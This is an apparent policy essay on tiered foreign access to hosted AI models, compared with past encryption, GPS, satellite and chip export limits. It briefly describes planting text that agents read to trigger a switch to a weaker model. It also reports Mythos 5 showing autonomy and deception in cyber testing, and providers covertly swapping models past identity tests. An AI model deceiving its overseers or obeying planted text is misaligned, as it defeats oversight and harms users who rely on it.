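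No published US rule describes this ladder. The Biden administration wrote one that set country-by-country caps on chip exports and would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The review process that the White House discussed with AI companies in August 2026 is secret, and officials had no plans to release it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The process covers only closed models, according to *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), so it excludes the open-weight models that foreigners would use instead.

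### China controls where the model runs

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or an API.

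In the June order, Lutnick counted an answer sent to a foreigner as an export, while the Chinese draft would leave answers unrestricted and control the movement of the model. The Chinese approach is much easier to enforce, because a ministry can find out whether a company has installed a model in a Malaysian data centre without anyone having to check users' nationality. It also keeps foreign customers dependent on servers that the provider controls, and it does not stop them from using the hosted model for AI research.

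The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. If a final version discouraged such releases, every recipient's best alternative to American models would improve more slowly, and American providers could offer older models than they can now.

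### The critics

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected that the restrictions abandoned the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. His argument is strongest against measures that also keep American firms from new models, as the June order did in practice and the GPT-5.6 preview did by design. An access tier that restricted only foreigners would reduce American companies' sales but would not slow their domestic customers.

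Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, made a different complaint in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). They argue that restricting a model just before its release does not slow development of the next one, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a shared crisis. Both points seem right, given that Anthropic released stronger models within three months and Britain's institute had been among the first to test Mythos.

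RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but it objects to tiers without published criteria or any recourse for those given less access. It contrasts the US approach with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in law when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. RUSI also warns that a company negotiating alone with the US government is easier to pressure than one that can point to a common standard.

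The government's case holds up against some of these objections. Nobody can take back a hacking tool once a hostile intelligence service has used it, and a pause of a few weeks does little harm if it gives software owners time to fix their systems. Kessler also told Congress that more regulation would not necessarily mean more national security. But a plan to give defenders a head start would include allied defenders, and the June 12 order barred them along with everyone else.

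### Did customers leave?

RUSI predicted that the cut-off would push other countries towards their own models or open-weight ones. It cited a British industry coalition, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a new package of EU measures for technological independence. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

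There is much less evidence that customers switched. Axios reported in late June that use of Chinese open models had surged on the aggregator OpenRouter, but it linked the rise to cost. ORF Middle East's figures show that the shift began long before the controls, with Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens rising from under 2 percent in October 2024 to more than 45 percent in April 2026.

The 18-day suspension probably changed little. Few firms can have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days, and they could keep using Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Suspending a model that foreign businesses had relied on for a year would be far more disruptive, and the Commerce Department has kept the power to do so.

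## What do earlier delayed or weakened exports show?

The restrictions of 2026 lasted weeks or months, which gave recipients little time to adapt. The United States has deliberately limited other technologies for years at a time. In the 1990s it let companies export only weak encryption, and it added errors to the civilian GPS signal. It has also limited the sharpness and frequency of American companies' satellite images, and since 2022 it has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China.

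### Short keys for foreign buyers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a very large number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. In the early 1990s, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015), it was illegal to export most American products with strong encryption. Exportable products had to use keys short enough to find by trying them all, usually at most 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

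Short encryption keys weakened security for harmless and harmful uses alike. They were meant to let the US government read foreign messages, but a foreign bank was paying for encryption that would stop anyone else from reading its messages. Forty-bit keys probably did stop casual thieves in 1995, but that protection shrank as computers got faster.

Buyers also had a substitute, because researchers had published strong encryption methods that foreign programmers could use to build strong products without American help. PGP, a free American program, had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The government lifted the limits in 1999, according to the abstract of a Black Hat talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). A timeline in *The legacy of export grade cryptography* dates the loosening for mass-market and open-source software to 2000.

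The weak versions remained in use more than fifteen years after the rule ended. In 1995 Netscape developed SSL, the first widely used system for securing web connections, with an "export mode" that either side could request. Later software kept that mode to stay compatible with old software. In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker sits between a browser and a website. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to export mode. The website replies with a weak 512-bit key, which a flawed browser accepts even though it didn't request one. The attacker then breaks the key and reads the traffic. By then, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck, breaking such a key took hours and could cost as little as $100.

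Researchers soon found two more attacks of this kind, Logjam and DROWN. The slides for *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) report that after a week of preparation, an attacker using Logjam could break each connection in under a minute. Up to 37 percent of trusted web servers were vulnerable in 2015 to attacks that used export-grade encryption against ordinary connections, and 16 percent were still vulnerable to DROWN in 2016. The news site LWN pointed out that one of the websites vulnerable to FREAK belonged to the US National Security Agency.

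A hosted model with a fallback, such as Fable, is similarly vulnerable because text that an agent reads can trigger the switch to a weaker model. Someone could try to hamper a competitor's agents by planting a passage about frontier training on a page those agents were likely to visit. But Anthropic could fix this on its own servers, while fixing export mode depended on thousands of website owners and browser makers.

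### Errors added to GPS

GPS satellites broadcast time signals, and a receiver works out its position from how long they take to arrive. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers had expected the military signal to be accurate to 10 metres and the civilian one to 100. The civilian signal was much more accurate than that, so from 1990 the US government deliberately made it less accurate under a policy called Selective Availability. The policy added small errors to the satellites' time signals, which left civilian positions accurate to within 100 metres 95 percent of the time, as Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability* explains. Military receivers used a secret key to remove the errors.

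Civilians also found a way to remove most of the error. A ground station that knows its exact location compares it with the position GPS gives and broadcasts the difference, which nearby receivers subtract. The US Coast Guard ran one of these services while another part of the government was adding the error. Pocket GPS World's *GPS Selective Availability lifted 10 years ago* says these corrections made the policy pointless.

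The US government switched off the GPS errors just after midnight on May 2, 2000. Threat assessments had found that this would have minimal impact on national security, according to a navigation textbook on O'Reilly. According to This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective*, the errors could have stayed until 2006, but the military had learned to deny the signal in a chosen area without affecting the rest of the world. Foreign competition may also have played a part. A senior US official announced the change at a conference in Edinburgh and aimed the message particularly at Europe, where governments were planning their own system, Galileo.

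Civilian users had lost a lot of accuracy. The official page *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that error would fall from 100 metres to 20, and *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives a measured error of 2.8 metres in the first few hours after the degradation ended. Americans had received the same degraded signal as everyone else, because a satellite cannot distinguish between civilian receivers.

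After the switch-off, the satellites could still degrade the signal. In September 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without that feature, which, according to the official page *Selective Availability*, would remove a source of uncertainty for civil users worldwide. For the seven years before that decision, users depended on the government's promise not to degrade the signal.

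Outside correction worked because the error was the same for every receiver in an area and anyone with a surveyed location could measure it. Customers can similarly work around limits on autonomy by using their own program to join short sessions into a long one. A delayed model is harder to correct because its errors vary from task to task, and knowing how to fix them usually takes a better model or an expert.

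### Coarser and less frequent satellite images

American companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to photograph the Earth from space. The government's aims conflicted, because the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) encouraged companies to build systems better than any foreign one but also let the government limit the data they collected and distributed, in case an adversary found the data useful.

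Some early licences made satellite companies wait 24 hours before selling their sharpest images. A day-old image is useless for tracking a convoy but still good for making a map. The delay worked because military users needed fresh images much more than most customers did. A three-month delay on an AI model would not affect one group much more than the other, because AI researchers and software companies want the newest model about equally.

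Later conditions limited how often a company could photograph sensitive places. Under conditions quoted by Breaking Defense, a company that wanted to exceed a benchmark rate at a listed location had to give 48 hours' notice. It could then take images for at most 25 minutes in any hour, in no more than three one-hour periods in 48 hours. That allows at most 75 minutes, or 2.6 percent of the time, which is enough to check progress on a building site but not to follow vehicles. An industry official called the limits "a big step backwards". A usage cap on AI models works similarly if office workers rarely reach it but a laboratory with thousands of agents reaches it at once.

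These restrictions applied to the seller, so American customers got the same limited images as foreign ones. In 2020 the Commerce Department relaxed many limits on radar, night-time and infrared images. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, conceded that the old rules "were too restrictive" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats*, 2020).

The 2020 system sorted companies into three tiers and put temporary conditions on the top one, which covered capabilities that no competitor matched. In August 2023, NOAA announced the removal of conditions that had lasted up to three years, according to SpaceNews. It dropped 39 conditions and allowed certain kinds of imaging over all but 1 percent of the Earth's surface, Breaking Defense reported. The radar company Umbra, which had been selling images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, promptly released one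 at 16 centimetres, according to Defense Daily. An image at that resolution can separate about 2.4 times as many points in the same area.

Expiry dates suit export conditions on goods whose substitutes are improving. The government could lift a condition without proving that a foreign company had caught up, and the companies knew the longest they would have to wait. A provider could set the same kind of limit for an AI tier, though three years would be far too long.

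### Slower links between chips

Of the four precedents, AI chips are the closest in subject and the only one for which the United States is still changing the terms. In October 2022 it barred exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the processing power that AI training needs but cut the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

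Link speed matters because developers train a large model on many chips, which constantly exchange results. As a hypothetical example, suppose chips spend 20 percent of a training run waiting for those exchanges. With links at four ninths of the speed, the waiting would grow to 45 percent of the original run time, and the whole run would take 25 percent longer. Developers can reduce the waiting by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time.

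*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed it around the chips' limits, including the slow links between them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's engineers wrote their own software for moving data between groups of chips and avoided a common way of splitting a model that relies heavily on fast links. V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it took about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token, a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed. This reduction in computation made up for having few chips but did not address the slow links.

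V3 shows that a good team could build a strong model on the weakened chip. We don't know whether, or how much, the weakness held the team back, because nobody has published what it would have achieved with full-speed links or how many experiments it gave up for lack of chips.

The government closed the gap after a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its link-speed test with one for performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size, to "preempt future workarounds". Officials said the change would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But China kept the chips it had already bought. DeepSeek published V3 fourteen months after the change, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek running its models for customers on H800s more than a year and a half after the ban.

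### A chip for running models but not training them

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of fast memory but much less processing power. The company's H200 has more than six times as much, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Training depends mainly on processing power, while running a finished model often depends more on memory. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that when running finished models, the H20 produced 20 percent more tokens a second on some work than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell in China.

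By its specifications, the H20 comes nearer to a perfect tier than anything else in these four cases. A Chinese bank that wanted to run a model lost little, while a laboratory needed more than six H20s to do the arithmetic of one H200. But laboratories now run models to build better ones, for example when they generate training data or have agents run experiments, so a chip that is good at running models helps AI research more each year. Any tier for hosted models that is meant to leave out one ability could have the same problem.

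The US government also wavered on the H20, halting sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### The H200 and the position in late 2026

Later in 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is older than Nvidia's current Blackwell and Rubin chips but not deliberately weakened. The policy had moved from weakening the chips to delaying them and limiting their number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets officials consider applications case by case if shipments to China stay below half of Nvidia's shipments to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order, and a US laboratory must test the chips before they leave.

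In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then, much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

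AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese approval by early November. On the mainland, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the rules allow. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed H200s to China without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion of that generation of chips in three months.

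Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips abroad. The export rules restricted where a chip went, not who used it, so a company in Shenzhen could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power. Without that share, a training run using all of the firms' computing power would take about 43 percent longer.

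A rule in force since November 19 is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, little more than a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Data centres with digital links between them count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among linked buildings.

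The first effects suggest that this matters more than slower links did. Tencent said its next-generation model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. Chinese factories cannot easily make up the shortfall. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

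The success of recent Chinese models is poor evidence that weak chips are enough, because their developers may have trained them on advanced chips. An analyst quoted in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) says that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, which they rent abroad or smuggle in. A White House adviser said that Moonshot had used high-end chips in Thailand. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled high-end chips. DeepSeek did not respond, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling.

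Nvidia has also lost a large share of the Chinese market since the controls began. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts its share before the ban at about 95 percent, and an analyst cited by Kok and colleagues puts it at 55 percent in 2025. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of the fall.

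### Which comparisons hold for hosted AI?

| Export | Substitute | Correction by users | Withdrawal after delivery | Harm to American users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short encryption keys | Yes, from published methods | Yes, with additional software | No | Yes, including flaws found in 2015 and 2016 |
| Degraded GPS | No good one | Yes, with ground stations | Yes, within minutes | Yes, for all civilians |
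| Limited satellite images | For some kinds of image | Hardly | Only for future images | Yes, the same limits applied |
| Reduced AI chips | Partly, from rented, smuggled and Chinese chips | Partly, with better software | No, unless rented | Little, though Nvidia lost sales |

A restriction can fail even without a good substitute if recipients can undo it. Degraded GPS had no good competitor, but the restriction failed because users could correct the signal cheaply. A provider that plans a tier around the best open-weight model should also consider how far a recipient could undo the tier's limits with a few months of engineering.

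American users suffered when they shared a system with the people the government wanted to restrict. Export mode stayed in everyone's browsers, and GPS had one civilian signal for the whole world. The reduced chips were a separate product, so American customers could ignore them. A tier with its own accounts and list of models would be separate in the same way. Anthropic's block on AI research applies to every Fable user, so it is more like GPS.

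Hosted AI is easier to control than any of the four earlier exports. The US government could change GPS for everyone at once but could not see who was using it, and it could choose who bought an H800 but could not alter the chip afterwards. The provider of a hosted model can control who uses it and can also change the service later. It can tighten a limit the same day it finds a gap, while the US government took a year to deal with the H800. The November rule brings chip policy closer to this kind of control, because it limits a service by the customer's ownership and the amount of computing power.

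The main difference in the other direction is that users can train a competing model on a model's answers. A GPS position does not help anyone build a satellite, and an encrypted message does not explain how to write better encryption. Saved answers lose value as better models appear, but the provider cannot take them back. Anthropic could close Alibaba's accounts, but Alibaba could still train on whatever it had saved from 151 million exchanges with Claude.

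## Would recipients accept a weaker tier, and what would make the offer credible?

A state that offers a restricted tier in return for a safety commitment needs the recipient's agreement, unlike in the 1990s, when nobody asked foreign banks whether they would accept 40-bit encryption keys. The recipient will weigh the tier against the open-weight models it can already use, whatever a rival supplier offers and what it would give up by making the commitment.

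Suppose the United States offers the same tier to two states. The tier removes 80 percent of the research uplift and keeps 80 percent of the economic value, so S and K are both 0.8. In return, each state must cap the size of its AI training runs and let inspectors check. The figures below are invented, are in billions of dollars a year, and count only what access adds beyond the outside option.

| | State with no AI laboratories | State with its own laboratories |
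|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic value, full access / tier | 10 / 8 | 10 / 8 |
| Value of research uplift, full access / tier | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Cost of the commitments | 1 | 12 |
| Net gain, full access / tier | 9 / 7 | 3 / −3 |

The state with no laboratories accepts the tier because it has no use for the missing research uplift, and a cap on training runs barely constrains it if it had not planned any. The state with laboratories would have accepted the cap in return for full access, but it refuses the tier. The restriction therefore loses the commitment that matters more. To get that state to accept, the United States would have to add something worth more than $3 billion a year, perhaps the security benefits that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists as an inducement.

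A rival supplier can change both answers. If China offered the state with no laboratories a hosted model worth $7.5 billion a year and asked for nothing in return, that state would refuse the American tier too. But a rival may set conditions. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a strategy in which great powers give middle powers access under exclusive deals, in exchange for natural resources or manufacturing capacity.

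### What could go wrong after signing?

The figures in the table apply only if the provider keeps its word. Suppose hospitals, banks and software firms in the state with no laboratories come to rely on the tier, and a sudden cut-off would cost the state $20 billion. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is q, the state's expected gain in billions of dollars is 7(1 − q) − 20q, which is positive only if q is below 26 percent. If the state could instead have a safe and unconditional alternative worth $4 billion, the tier would be the better choice only if q were below 11 percent.

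Reducing q from 10 to 2 percent would add about $2.2 billion a year to this state's expected gain. Upgrading the state to full access while q stayed at 10 percent would add $1.8 billion. A more reliable tier can therefore be worth more to a recipient than one with fuller access, and improving reliability gives away no research uplift. After the June 2026 suspension, few governments would estimate q to be near zero.

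The provider can also reduce the value of access without ending it. Leicht warns that suppliers may raise prices or reduce the supply, and a country cannot stockpile AI capability against a shortage as it can oil. AI Frontiers expects a state that dominates AI economically to prefer subtle adjustments of this kind to cut-offs. Weakening the model itself would be even harder to notice, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 was meant to go unnoticed. A fixed lag can also become much more damaging if AI progress accelerates.

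Giving up a frontier programme makes the recipient more vulnerable to all of this, because its researchers leave and its chips age. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side makes a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the other keeps its promise, and the other can then demand better terms. Those demands need not concern AI. In *Cut Off*, Leicht notes that the Trump administration has stalled technology deals over food safety standards.

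### Influence, independence and conditional access

Tech Policy Press describes AI benefit-sharing as a form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid but possibly with larger effects, because middle powers are less able to supply AI than aid. Its article suggests that large buyers use their markets to bargain. India, OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand both access to American models and the means to develop frontier AI at home. A restricted tier would give India only the access.

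Anyone who wants influence over the recipient has a reason to preserve the threat of withdrawing access. Every promise that makes the weaker tier more reliable weakens that threat, so a provider that keeps its leverage should expect recipients to value the offer less.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks importing states can either adopt American or Chinese AI and risk restrictions, data theft and worse terms of trade, or limit their use of it and fall behind economically and militarily. Its blueprint recommends that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, which several rich states could share.

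Chips are a bigger obstacle. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with more than a million in the United States. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, expect a substantial gap between Europe and the United States to remain through 2030. Developers can now spread a training run across data centres in several countries, but nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques for this at the scale of the largest models.

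Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that even guaranteed access would not give customers a say in how a developer trains or tests its models. In July 2026, Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber testing, and Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Customers can stop using such a model but cannot retrain it.

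A joint project could be useful even if its models stayed behind the frontier. Stanford FSI notes that domestic capacity may deter a supplier from cutting a country off, since the threat is weaker if the country has an alternative. Leicht objects that governments tend to protect such projects by pushing their own firms towards inferior models, and that they admit failure too late. Leicht would still keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies. A safety agreement that banned all large training runs would rule out even a fallback of this kind, while a cap set somewhat below the frontier would allow it but leave the recipient closer to a frontier programme of its own.

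Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) defends conditional access. It argues that wide access below the frontier sustains American companies and their influence, while a rival given frontier access could copy whatever it received. It also argues that Europe would find dependence on China deeper and harder to contest than dependence on America. But it predicts that American leverage will last only while the capability gap is large and the terms are credible. It therefore proposes a framework that sets out for allies what determines their level of access, when Washington can restrict it and how they are protected against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers.

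Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls a similar approach "informed dependence" and recommends written terms for access and suspension. This approach seems the most practical for most states, because even members of a joint frontier project would need imported AI for years while they built it. Its value depends on whether the written terms would hold.

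### A written release schedule

A contract could promise recipients each new model within, say, three months of its public release in the provider's home country. This would stop the provider from gradually lengthening the delay. It would not cover a model that the provider keeps in limited preview for a year, but the contract could instead count the three months from when the provider gives the model to, for example, its hundredth domestic customer.

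Another clause in the contract could release a model automatically once an open-weight model matches it on an agreed index. The provider would give up very little, because withholding the model would then achieve almost nothing. By early December 2026, this clause would have released every Anthropic model older than Fable 5.1.

A schedule's main weakness is that a company cannot bind its government. If Anthropic had promised the EU's cybersecurity agency a date in mid-June, the Commerce Department's order would have forced it to break the promise. The US government would therefore have to sign the schedule too and specify when security concerns can override a release date, though a later administration could still withdraw.

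### A lag that shortens with compliance

The lag might start at three months and fall by a month for each year that inspectors find no breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar rule for advanced chips, under which states that ignored the safety rules could not buy them until they complied. A shrinking lag gives the recipient more to lose each year. The reward could be large, since a three-month delay in late 2026 takes away more than half of the extra economic value of full access.

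Somebody other than the provider has to judge compliance, or the provider could allege a breach whenever it wanted a longer lag. The recipient could also comply until the later years of the agreement, when its lag would be shortest and models may be far more useful for AI research, and then use a nearly current model to restart its own programme. The provider could guard against this by shortening the lag for ordinary work while keeping a block on AI research throughout.

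### Notice before withdrawal

The June order left Anthropic's customers no time to prepare. With six months' notice, a hospital could test a replacement model before it lost the original. If notice halved the $20 billion loss in the example, the state with no laboratories could accept a yearly cut-off risk of up to 41 percent instead of 26.

A provider that thinks a model is dangerous won't keep it running for six months. It might accept a narrower promise that lets it withdraw its newest model at once but requires it to keep the previous one available during the notice period. Customers had something like this in June, when they could still use Opus 4.8. People also know more about the dangers of an older model, and open-weight models may already have similar abilities.

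Leicht suggests a way to enforce such promises without a court. A recipient could offer cheap energy for American data centres on its territory in return for guaranteed frontier access. If the supplier broke the guarantee, the recipient could cut the power, leaving the supplier with an expensive data centre it could not use. American companies would also have a reason to lobby against any government order to cut the recipient off. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates has made a comparable bargain, using its capital and energy to gain access to advanced models. This protection suits only states with such resources to offer, and it would probably fail if Washington thought national security was at stake.

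### Tests of which model is answering

A recipient might pay for one model and receive a weaker one, on every request or only on some. This already happens in the unofficial resale market. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites measurements in which nearly 46 percent of unofficial services failed a model identity check.

Zhang and colleagues' own test, IRIS, needs only a model's answers. Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and different models tend to produce different patterns. The tester requests random digits or strings from a service many times and compares the answers with those from a copy of the model known to be genuine. In simulations of a service that used a substitute for 30 percent of requests, 80 queries detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average. The test wrongly flagged an honest service less than 2 percent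 of the time. But the 85 percent average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were hard to tell apart, in some cases because they were closely related. A provider that wanted to cheat would probably substitute a closely related model, such as the previous version.

For a closed model, the recipient could open an ordinary account in the provider's own country and use it as the genuine copy for comparison. If the two accounts' answers matched, the recipient was probably getting the same model as domestic customers. It still would not know whether the provider weakened answers on certain subjects, because a request for random digits would not trigger that kind of safeguard. To find out, it would have to give both accounts the same real tasks, including sensitive ones.

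A determined provider could also recognise a test and send it to the promised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns of this and concludes that no software test reliably catches such a provider. One statistical test in the paper did no better than chance when a compressed version of the model answered a fifth of the requests.

Anyone who holds the weights can check a hosted model much more precisely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that reruns a request with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. If the model is the same, more than 98 percent of the tokens match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to detect a heavily compressed model. The recipient of a hosted tier doesn't have the weights, but an auditor whom both sides trust could hold them.

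Another way to verify the model is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which software and weights it is running. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records intermediate results for each request and the customer recomputes part of the work inside such an environment. Cai and colleagues found that running a small model this way reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3 percent. Lost output is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for small models, but the provider has to agree to the checks.

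A failed test would not prove bad faith. Karvonen and colleagues note that a bug in Anthropic's own service made its answers much worse for weeks, undetected. A contract should give the provider a short time to explain and repair a fault before any penalty applies.

### More than one supplier

Leicht advises states to import models from several suppliers and build software that can switch between them. Chatham House adds that governments should set money aside and negotiate with alternative suppliers before they need them. The EU had a second supplier in OpenAI while it waited for Mythos.

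Buying from several American suppliers gives a recipient less protection against the American government. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent yearly chance of cutting off the recipient for its own reasons, and there is a 5 percent chance that Washington orders both to do so. The recipient's risk of losing all access is about 10 percent if it uses one supplier and still just over 5 percent if it uses both. A third American supplier would barely reduce the risk further. A Chinese or European supplier would help more, but Chatham House warns that buying from all sides can make all of them suspicious. The provider may also insist on exclusivity, which would rule out using several suppliers.

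### A reserve held by a third party

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known bargain in which states give up a dangerous technology and receive help with its peaceful uses. Most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the text of Article IV, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out the American reading, under which a state can claim these benefits only if it keeps its non-proliferation promises.

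That right is worth little to a state whose supplier stops delivering fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years. A member can buy from this fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supply to a power plant and the member can't get fuel anywhere else. It also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a clean inspection record. It must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and use the uranium only for reactor fuel. It can't enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

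The Arms Control Association (2015) traces the idea of the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank to a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower. The bank opened in 2019. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant that stores the uranium says that no state has ever asked for any, so the bank's promise to supply it is untested. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the ordinary market may work so well that nobody needs it.

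For AI, a neutral state or agency could hold the weights of a recent model and enough chips to run it, and start the service if a recipient that had kept its promises lost access. The IAEA's conditions for release would transfer fairly well to such a reserve, but uranium is much easier to keep in reserve than AI. Fuel bought in 2019 still works, while an open-weight model may overtake a stored AI model within months, so the provider would have to deposit each new model soon after release. Stolen weights, unlike a stolen cylinder of uranium, could also be copied without limit.

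Inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they have no comparable way to separate computer code that helps a hospital from code that helps an AI laboratory. Nuclear fuel has suppliers in several countries. Kazakh and French companies filled the bank, and Russia and the United States keep their own reserves. An importer of frontier AI has far fewer sellers to choose from, and one government has power over most of them.

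The NPT allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and they keep that right if they buy from the fuel bank. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium. On that comparison, an agreement that banned frontier training would require members to give up more than the NPT does and offer a less dependable supply in return. Critics already object that the NPT unfairly divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and an AI agreement would invite the same complaint.

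A more modest reserve could hold chips and the best open-weight model its members were willing to use. It would keep essential services running without requiring the provider to deposit any secret weights, though it would not restore frontier access.

### When a new model proves dangerous

Any guarantee strong enough to reassure the recipient also limits what the provider can do in an emergency. Suppose someone discovers, a week after a model's release, that it can help design a dangerous pathogen despite its safeguards. The provider would need to switch the model off within hours. A promise of six months' notice would rule that out, and the provider would not control a copy held in a neutral reserve.

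Chicago Policy Review proposes keeping withdrawal as an emergency safeguard, not as a routine means of pressure. But the guarantee is weak if the provider alone decides what counts as an emergency. In June, Washington and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 was an emergency.

An emergency exception would be harder to abuse if the provider also lost something by using it. The contract could require the provider to withdraw the model from its own citizens as well, unless an independent panel agreed that only foreign use was dangerous. A suspension could end after 30 days unless the panel approved an extension, and the previous model could stay available in the meantime. Alternatively, the provider could be allowed to withdraw a model for any reason but have to pay compensation from a deposit. In the example, a deposit of $20 billion would cover the loss of the state with no laboratories.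 The provider could still act within hours, and the recipient would not have to trust its motives.

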